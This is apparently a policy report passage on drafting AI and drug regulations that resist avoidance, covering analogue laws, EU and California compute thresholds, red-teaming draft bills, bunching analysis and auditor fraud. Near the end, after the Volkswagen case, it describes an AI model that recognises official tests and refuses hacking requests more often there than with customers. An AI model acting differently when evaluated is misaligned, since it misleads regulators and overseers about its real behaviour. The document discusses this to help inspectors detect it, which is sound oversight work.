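Appeals courts have generally upheld the statute, but they haven't settled how to compare two molecules. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the NACDL (2015), an association of criminal defence lawyers, complained that circuits used markedly different tests. In a later case about XLR-11, a synthetic form of cannabis, the defendants said that experts on both sides had agreed there was no objective scientific standard. The judge told the jurors to give the words their everyday meaning, and they convicted. Both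 accounts come from the defence, but they point to a real difficulty, because jurors who weren't chemists had to decide a question of chemistry that the experts could not settle.

A court would have even more trouble deciding whether two training methods are "substantially similar" than whether two molecules are. Chemists can at least draw the molecules and see which atoms differ, but machine-learning experts could disagree about whether deleting a training example is similar to giving it a score of zero.

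A more precise clause lists the changes that leave something covered by the rule. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, defined by specified alterations to the fentanyl molecule. A chemist could check a new compound against that definition before making it. But the definition covers only one family of drugs, and nitazenes, opioids with a different structure, began to spread soon afterwards.

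New York made a similar attempt for AI with its clause on models distilled from a frontier model. The March 2026 amendments removed that clause, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

### Britain's ban by effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the substances it covers by their effect alone, with no similarity test. It bans the supply of anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", meaning anything that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition covers coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. It also exempts activities such as research and health care, and punishes possession only in prisons and other places of custody.

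The government wanted to end what it called "cat and mouse" with sellers of "legal highs", new drugs not yet on any list of banned drugs. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared the situation before and after the Act's ban began in May 2016.

| Measure | 2015/16 | 2016/17 |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who had used these drugs in the past year | 244,000 (0.7%) | 143,000 (0.4%) |
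| Share of those aged 16 to 24 who had done so | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Telephone enquiries to the national poisons service about these drugs, years to May | 464 | 143 |
| Adults starting treatment in England | 2,042 | 1,450 |
| Adults in treatment in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| New substances identified in the UK | 8 | 8 |

Within six months of the ban, police had identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs, and 31 specialist shops had closed. Of 104 British websites thought to be selling them, only 19 were still active when the ban began. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and synthetic cannabis became stronger. Deaths involving the drugs fell in England and Wales but rose in Scotland.

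Not all of the improvement came from the Act. Poisons enquiries had already fallen from 669 to 464 in the year before it took effect, when police and local councils were closing shops under other laws. In December 2016 the government also moved many synthetic cannabis compounds to the older drug law. The household survey missed people in prison and many homeless people, two groups in which use stayed high. Still, use fell by about two-fifths in one year while overall drug use didn't change, so it seems fair for the Home Office to conclude that the Act probably drove much of the fall. Burgess disagrees, arguing in a 2021 University of Glasgow thesis, *An evaluation of the Psychoactive*, that the Act failed to achieve its goals.

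The wording held up well in court. Sellers of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) argued that it was a medicine and later that it was not psychoactive, but the Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. Crown courts also rejected challenges over synthetic cannabis. The effect test is easier to apply than a similarity test because a laboratory can check how a substance acts on cells.

Chemists nevertheless kept producing new drugs. The Home Office suggests that one reason may be that selling a new compound carries a lighter sentence than selling a drug listed under the older law. Another may be that the market is global and other countries still use lists. A catch-all for AI could leave the same incentive to avoid the specific rule if its own duties were lighter.

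### The objection from fair notice

A broad clause gives people less notice of what the law forbids, and it can deter harmless work. Suppose a developer expects to earn €2 million from a new way of cleaning training data, but its lawyers see a 10% chance that the effect clause covers it. If the fine is €35 million, the expected fine is €3.5 million, which is more than the developer would earn, so it abandons a project that is probably lawful.

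Another problem is that when many companies do something that may fall under the clause, officials can choose which one to pursue. They might pick the most dangerous case or a company that has criticised the government, and the clause doesn't help a court tell which they did.

An advance ruling could save the project in the example. The developer describes its plan, and the regulator states in writing whether the rule applies. Paying €50,000 for a ruling is worthwhile if it protects a profit of €2 million. But a slow answer can be useless to a developer that changes its training methods every week, and the regulator needs staff who understand the plan. Tax authorities are also reluctant to give rulings on anti-avoidance rules. In 2010 the US Internal Revenue Service announced that it would not rule privately on whether its "economic substance" doctrine was relevant to a transaction. That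 doctrine denies tax benefits to deals with no real purpose beyond tax. A regulator that answers every such question shows avoiders where the limit is, so it could refuse questions about hypothetical projects.

A safe harbour assures developers that they are outside the ban if they take specified precautions. The EU recently combined one with an effect test. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the ban if it intends its system for this purpose. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes. The recitals' examples of safeguards include filtering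 outputs and training the model to refuse. Terms of service that forbid misuse would probably not be enough on their own.

This wording covers any image generator, however it works. It gives companies less certainty than a checklist would, because adequate safeguards have to reflect the state of the art. But a company could satisfy a fixed checklist for years after users had learned to get around every safeguard on it.

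A requirement of intent or knowledge protects people who didn't realise what they were doing. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts" that he had compared to cocaine and methamphetamine. According to publicdefenders.us, he labelled them "not for human consumption", words taken from the analogue statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove either that he knew the law controlled the drugs or that he knew the features that made them analogues. The Ninth Circuit (2015) relied on that decision when it rejected a vagueness challenge, reasoning that having to prove knowledge eases the problem of notice.

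This reply is only partly convincing. A chemist may know a compound's structure and effects exactly and still not know whether a jury will call it "substantially similar" to something else. A purpose test works better, since a developer normally knows whether it changed its training to get round the ban. The regulator has to prove that purpose from emails, planning documents or a change with no technical benefit. A company that expects an investigation will keep its reasons out of its emails, so the comparison with rivals in unregulated countries is also useful.

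### When a precise rule is worth its cost

Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do that work in advance when they write a precise rule, whereas a general standard such as "reasonable care" leaves courts and legal advisers to do it in each case. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit conduct that happens often.

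Whether a rule or a standard costs less depends on the number of cases. In an invented example, suppose a rule costs €5 million to write and €10,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs €500,000 to write and €100,000 per case to apply. Their total costs are equal at 50 cases. For ten frontier developers with one case each, the standard costs €1.5 million and the rule €5.1 million. For 1,000 companies that fine-tune models, also with one case each, the standard costs €100.5 million and the rule €15 million.

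David Weisbach added avoidance to this analysis in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A precise rule produces the wrong result in some unusual cases, which does little harm while they stay rare. But taxpayers look for those cases and arrange their transactions to match, so the mistake becomes common. The lawmaker then adds another rule, with its own mistakes. Weisbach argued that adding a broad anti-abuse standard to the rules can make the law simpler, because the drafter no longer has to anticipate every unusual case.

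Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan were more doubtful in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), arguing that businesses faced with a broad principle press for guidance, which then gives them new wording to work around. In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), Frederick Schauer described how judges add exceptions to rules until they resemble standards, and add tests to standards until they resemble rules.

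For AI, Kaplow's analysis favours a fairly broad clause for the few frontier developers, which have large legal departments and do unusual things. Thousands of smaller companies need precise rules and safe harbours. Weisbach's point supports backing those precise rules with an avoidance clause too. McBarnet and Whelan's warning matters most after adoption, when companies ask for guidance. A regulator can answer with examples and state that they are not exhaustive.

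### How the EU added models to a law about uses

Changing a rule is easiest before it becomes law. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 applied its main duties to particular uses, such as screening job applicants, so it dealt poorly with general-purpose models that could support thousands of products. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, shows that legislators were already working on this gap before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, though people often say ChatGPT exposed it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that lobbied for the change, so he has some interest in telling the story this way.

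The institute and others had warned about the gap in an August 2021 consultation. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the EU's Council of national governments, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed treating such models independently of other AI systems. By the end of that year, the governments had agreed on some duties for providers of general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a tiered regime for foundation models, and negotiators combined the two positions that December.

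The final Act kept the rules on uses and added a layer for models, with the strictest duties for those that carry systemic risk. This was a real fix because it added a new trigger instead of broadening the old one. But more than two years passed between the first warnings and the agreement, and the Commission could not enforce the new duties until August 2026. ChatGPT's release probably made the strictest duties politically possible, so this history is a poor guide to what happens without such an event.

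### Four ways to change a rule after adoption

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires and empowers the Commission to amend the compute threshold as technology develops, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is EU legislation that it adopts itself. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three, but they can't rewrite the text. The process could take less than a year.

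The Commission seems not to have used its power to update the compute threshold, despite pressure to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In November 2025 the CCIA, a lobby group for large technology firms, called the threshold "outdated", according to Euronews (2025). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change in April 2026.

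Meanwhile the EU amended other parts of the Act by ordinary legislation, which is supposed to be slower. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. They had a strong reason to hurry, because duties for high-risk systems were due to apply that August. The Commission has no such deadline for deciding about the threshold.

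An update can also loosen a rule. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth is a reason to raise thresholds, while more efficient training is a reason to lower them. Because a single number can't solve both problems, the power to add benchmarks may be more useful than the power to change the threshold. With benchmarks, the Commission could exempt large, weak models and still include small, strong ones.

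California's annual review of SB 53's definitions produces only advice, and changing the definitions takes a new statute. If the Department of Technology gives its advice in January, the legislature might pass a bill by September that takes effect the following January. Either house or the governor can stop the bill. This process has not been tested yet, though the dispute over the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds has already started.

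An expiry date forces a decision, but it also lets anyone whose vote is needed for renewal end the rule by doing nothing. The American assault-weapons ban ended this way. The temporary order on fentanyl-related substances was due to expire in February 2020, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made the ban permanent in July 2025. Congress had little trouble agreeing that fentanyl was dangerous, and it might find a limit on AI research much harder to renew. A drafter could instead keep the rule permanent and let only its numerical threshold expire. For example, a compute threshold could fall by half each year unless the regulator published reasons for choosing another figure. Delay would then make the rule stricter, and companies that disliked this would press the regulator to act.

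A technical body can act quickly if the law lets it make the decision. The US export-control bureau's 2026 rule on remote access to chips took effect the day it was published. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition of frontier models and update it regularly, in consultation with industry. People who can test models would then make the decision. But a court might find that Congress had delegated too much, and the companies consulted may shape the definition to suit themselves.

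A body that only gives advice is much weaker. In December 2016 Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs recommended temporary one-year bans on etizolam and several other drugs. The minister refused because they would have removed the offence of possessing these drugs in prison. The council revised its advice in February 2017, and permanent controls followed in June. The refusal was reasonable, and the minister could explain it to Parliament, but it delayed controls by some months.

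| Device | How fast it can act | Who can block it | Whether anyone has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's power over the EU threshold | Months | The Commission by waiting; Parliament or the Council by objecting | Apparently not for the compute threshold |
| California's annual review | About a year from advice to law | Either house or the governor | First advice due in January 2027 |
| Expiry date | On a fixed day | Anyone needed to renew the rule | Yes, for weapons and drugs |
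| Technical body with power to decide | Weeks or months | Its political superiors or a court | Yes, for drugs and chip exports; only proposed for defining frontier models |

### Matching the repair to the failure

Neither a catch-all clause nor a power to update helps much with a breach, because someone who lies about a model's training can also lie under broader wording. For the other two failures, the choice between the clause and the power depends mainly on whether the developer meant to escape the rule.

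| Failure | Catch-all clause | Power to update |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Best repair. Use a purpose test for deliberate schemes, and an effect test with a safe harbour where purpose is hard to prove | Useful for closing a known gap, but the developer has already benefited and may find another |
| Breach | Removes some excuses, but the regulator still needs records, inspections and penalties | Little use, unless the regulator can also add reporting duties |
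| Drift | A purpose test fails because nobody meant to escape. An effect test may work if someone can measure the effect | Best repair, if the regulator has a deadline and can change the kind of trigger as well as the number |

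## Testing a draft rule before adoption and watching it afterwards

A catch-all clause covers some gaps the drafter missed, but it is safer to find gaps before adoption by asking people to look for ways to evade the draft rule. After adoption, the regulator can watch for signs that developers have found others.

### Attacking a licence clause

Suppose a state legislator drafts this clause:

"A company must hold a licence to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and offer it to the public in the state."

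A draft rule can be tested in five steps. All the costs, percentages and numbers of models in this example are invented, including the $20 million that a licence costs a company in testing, paperwork and delay.

The first step is to state the harm without naming any technology, such as "Many people die or lose essential services because a company made or used something dangerous without checking it." Writing this sentence already reveals a weakness in the clause, because a company can cause the harm without offering anything to the public.

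In step two, the drafter gives the clause and the sentence to a small group of engineers and lawyers and asks how a company could obey the clause and still cause the harm. An engineer who has trained large models may know that a smaller one can do nearly the same work. A lawyer is more likely to notice that "and" joins two acts, so two companies could each perform one. The drafter should bar the group's members from advising developers for a year or two, since they will know the clause's loopholes.

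Step three is to score each suggestion. The costs in the table include lost sales.

| Way to obey the clause and still cause the harm | Cost to the developer | Capability kept | Chance that the regulator notices within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company trains the model and its sister company offers it | $0.2 million | 100% | 90% |
| Sell the model only to businesses | $6 million | 100% | 80% |
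| Train with 9 × 10^25 operations and use distillation to make up the difference | $12 million | 95% | 30% |
| Use the model only in-house and sell the results | $15 million | 100% | 10% |
| Stop doing business in the state | $400 million | 100% | 100% |

Leaving the state costs far more than a licence, so the drafter can ignore that route. Using a sister company costs almost nothing and defeats the clause completely. A court might reject the arrangement, but the drafter shouldn't rely on that. The last column shows which gaps could wait for an amendment. The regulator would soon hear about sister companies but might never hear about in-house use, so the drafter should deal with in-house use now, even though it costs the developer more than using a sister company.

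### Three versions, and where to stop

Step four is to redraft. The second version reads:

"A company that does business in the state must hold a licence before it uses a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or lets anyone else use it. Companies under common control count as one company. Testing a model does not count as using it."

The new text covers sister companies, sales to businesses and in-house use. In step five, the drafter checks it against a list of harmless projects. The first version didn't cover a weather service that uses a very large model to make its forecasts, because the service never offered the model to anyone. Under the new text, the service needs a $20 million licence.

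The second version also fails against the 9 × 10^25 model, which still costs $8 million less than a licence. The third version therefore lowers the threshold but asks for less at first:

"A company that does business in the state must send the regulator the results of specified tests before it uses, or lets anyone else use, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. If the model scores above the regulator's limit, the company must also hold a licence. If a company trains one model on the output of another that it owns, the operations for both count towards the 10^25."

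The draft keeps the sentences on common control and testing. The tests cost $1 million, and the weather service would need nothing more. Some published proposals also use two levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set compute thresholds. Three of those four set a ban above one threshold and licensing or monitoring above a lower one. The thresholds for the ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so even people who favour strict limits disagree by a factor of 1,000 about where to set them.

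An independent company can get around the third version by buying millions of answers from another company's licensed model and using them to train a small model with fewer than 10^25 operations. This costs $13 million, including lost sales, compared with $21 million for the tests and a licence, and the small model keeps 80% of the capability. A fourth version could count the operations behind any output used in training, whoever owned the model that produced it. But that would also cover a hospital that used 1,000 answers from a commercial chatbot to train a small program to sort X-ray reports, along with hundreds of similar projects.

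The drafter needs a rough estimate of the harm to decide whether the fourth version is worth adopting. Suppose companies put ten dangerous models into use each year, and each one that escapes the rule has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage from each model that escapes is then $50 million. The table also assumes, generously, that a licence removes the danger.

| Version | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Cost of complying | Expected damage from models that escape |
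|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | $60 million | $400 million |
| Second | 5 | 3 | $160 million | $250 million |
| Third | 9 | 40 | $229 million | $50 million |
| Fourth | 10 | 500 | $710 million | $0 |

Moving from the second version to the third costs $69 million and prevents $200 million of expected damage. Moving to the fourth costs another $481 million and prevents only $50 million more in expected damage, so the drafter should stop at the third.

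That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If a model that escaped the rule carried $500 million of expected damage, the fourth version would be worth its cost. Nobody can estimate this figure well, so the drafter should publish it and let critics redo the calculation. It may also be cheaper to close the last gap by requiring licensed companies to watch for customers who buy answers in bulk. The work would then fall on nine companies instead of the hospital.

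### What people found when they attacked real bills

In *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, Chilson (2024) red-teamed California's SB 1047, meaning he attacked it on purpose to find its weaknesses, while the legislature was still considering it. Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, opposed the bill. He examined how officials might abuse it, not how developers might evade it.

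In one of Chilson's scenarios, a contractor checks a security update with a tool built on a large AI model, and the tool misses a fault. Millions of computers stop working, causing $400 million of damage, and a woman suffers kidney damage when her home dialysis machine fails. The bill set a threshold of $500 million for such damage, but it also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity". Chilson argued that an ambitious prosecutor would call $400 million comparable, pursue the model's developer because it was richer and more famous than the contractor, and cite the accident itself as evidence of poor precautions.

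In his other scenario, an official wants to stop AI development altogether. Earlier drafts required developers to certify a model's safety before training it, and the official could have claimed a power to reject the certificate. The later draft only required developers to "transmit" their safety plan. Chilson thought this weakened the claim, although the official could still investigate the plan and perhaps get an injunction to halt work in the meantime.

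The scenarios show that step five needs more than a list of harmless projects, because the result also depends on who enforces the rule. But Chilson argued only the prosecutor's side, and a judge might well have refused to let "comparable severity" override the $500 million threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court considered these readings.

Yew and colleagues looked for ways a developer could evade the EU AI Act. Besides the tactics already described, they suggest that a company adapting a high-risk system could change its behaviour with written instructions instead of fine-tuning. The company could then deny having made a "substantial modification", which would bring heavier duties, even if users saw the same result. They also suggest that a developer could spread training over many separate devices, making the total number of operations hard to count. Their remedies include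 independent risk assessments and technical standards for counting the operations in such training. They do not estimate what each tactic would cost, so a legislator can't tell from their list which gaps to close first.

Less formal reviews of a draft can also help. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* found possible loopholes and places where the bill might restrict too much. *Thoughts on SB 1047* proposed several changes and took its writer about four hours, including reading the bill. Legislative staff also do some of this work. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1047 proposed removing an exemption, letting officials update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and requiring outside audits from 2028. A legislature could ask such staff to publish the attacks they tried as well as the amendments they recommend.

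### Bunching just below a limit

Once a rule is in force, its effects may show up in the figures that companies report. One such effect is bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a limit. If a tax starts at an income of $50,000 and unusually many people report $49,900, some of them have probably adjusted their income, or what they report, to avoid the tax.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for bunching in the weights of Japanese cars. Japan sets fuel-economy targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the older of the two sets of rules they studied, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg, but only 10.5 for a car of 1,520 kg. A manufacturer could therefore lower its target by adding a little weight.

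The data covered every new vehicle on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, with between 1,100 and 1,700 versions each year. Ito and Sallee counted the versions in each 10 kg weight group. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups at the steps, to estimate how many cars there would have been at each weight without the steps. They assumed that the extra cars at each step would otherwise have weighed just less than the step, and raised the curve at those lighter weights until the totals matched.

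At 1,520 kg they found 3.75 times as many versions as the curve predicted, an excess of about 285 over eight years. They estimate that the rule led manufacturers to make about 10% of all vehicles on the market heavier, by an average of 110 kg. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the rule's purpose, and are more dangerous to other people on the road. The study roughly estimates the cost of the added danger at $1 billion a year.

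In 2009 the government introduced new targets with steps at different weights, and the clusters moved to the new steps. This is the best evidence that the rule caused the bunching, because buyers had no reason to start preferring exactly those weights that year.

### Looking for bunching in training compute

A regulator could apply the same method to AI by plotting the training compute of every model and looking for a cluster just below 10^26 operations, with a gap just above. If a state later lowered its threshold to 10^25, the regulator could check whether the cluster moved too. This would help distinguish avoidance from the effects of more efficient training, which should spread models over a range of lower figures rather than gather them just under the threshold.

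However, there are very few models to plot. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Suppose that, without a rule, a fifth of the models near the threshold would fall just below it. Finding four out of ten there would be double the expected number, but a count at least that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time. With 40 out of 100, that chance falls to less than one in 10,000.

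*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 operations to train, and two of them had taken more than 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. If those forecasts are roughly right, the test could become useful within a few years, and sooner for the EU's threshold (10^25) than for California's (10^26).

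Training compute figures are mostly secret. If outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations might appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, which would make any cluster of models just below the threshold hard to see. The regulator will lack the figures too if the law requires reports only on models above the threshold, because the suspicious models are below it. A drafter could require a short confidential report on every model above a tenth of the threshold, giving the compute total, the method of counting and the date. The report would trigger no other duties.

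Even with these reports, a cluster would not show whether companies had kept their training runs small or underreported their compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's threshold assumes that somebody can reliably measure or report training compute. A cluster is a reason to inspect particular companies' records, but it does not prove that any of them did something wrong.

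### Auditors who reported what the client wanted

False reports can also bunch just below a limit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent ones from the same factories. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention, and 29% falsely showed compliance. For particulates (fine dust and soot), auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit when the true figure was 59%.

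Researchers ran a two-year experiment with a state's pollution regulator on 473 factories. Auditors depended on the factories for work, and some charged less than it cost to take the measurements. For half of the factories, the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a separate agency repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most.

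A bipartisan bill in the US Congress would require audits of frontier developers by organisations licensed by a federal centre, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Licensing is unlikely to be enough, because it was not enough in Gujarat, where auditors had to renew an official certification every two years. The bill's drafters should also decide who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who repeats part of the work. For training compute, a second auditor could recalculate the total for one model in five from the logs and electricity records, without telling the first auditor which models it would check.

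### Volkswagen and the test that its cars could recognise

Volkswagen's cheating would have escaped both a search for bunching and a second reading under the same conditions. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing illegal software in its diesel cars. According to the agency's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised an official test from signs that included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. The cars turned their emissions controls fully on only during the test, and in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the research service of the US Congress, reported that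 nearly half a million cars in the US had the software.

The laboratory readings were accurate, so repeating the test would have given the same result. Volkswagen also didn't need to aim just inside the limit, because its cars could pass comfortably. Measurements under different conditions exposed the cheating. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery to a 2014 analysis by West Virginia University researchers, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, that raised questions about the cars' emissions in use. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding checks to look for software that cheats emissions tests, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

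Inspectors could check how an AI model behaves in ordinary use, much as they might test a car on the road. They could take a random sample of real conversations, with names removed, and compare the model's behaviour with its test results. If the model refused 99% of requests for help with hacking during the official test but only 80% of similar requests from customers, the inspectors should find out why. They could also send their own requests through ordinary customer accounts, without warning the developer.

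A gap between the two results would not prove fraud. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and customers may phrase requests in ways the test's designers never thought of. In either case, the official score is too optimistic, and the regulator should stop relying on it until someone has explained the gap.

### Incident reports and staff who speak up

Incident reports can reveal drift that no audit would find, as long as companies must also report incidents involving systems outside the main rule. Suppose a regulator receives 20 reports of serious incidents in a year, and 12 involve models below the compute threshold. The threshold is then missing more than half of the reported incidents, even if every company has obeyed the law. A low number of reports is much weaker evidence, as with the missing bias audits in New York.

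Employees are often the only people who know why a company made a choice. The records may show that a training run stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations, but an engineer may remember a meeting in which a lawyer asked for that number. A regulator needs such evidence to enforce a catch-all clause that depends on purpose.

Laws that protect whistleblowers often cover only reports of illegal conduct or danger, so an engineer who reports lawful avoidance might have no protection. A drafter can fix this by also protecting confidential reports to the regulator about "any arrangement made to keep a model outside this act". Chilson lists a disgruntled employee misusing such protections among the scenarios he did not test. Limiting the protection to confidential reports would reduce that danger, because an official could check a false accusation before it reached the newspapers.

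Someone also has to act on what the regulator learns. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California act because it states that it may become outdated but provides only for an annual report. A statute could instead specify what triggers a formal review. For example, if more than a third of a year's serious incidents involved systems outside the rule, the regulator might have 90 days to propose a change or explain publicly why none is needed.
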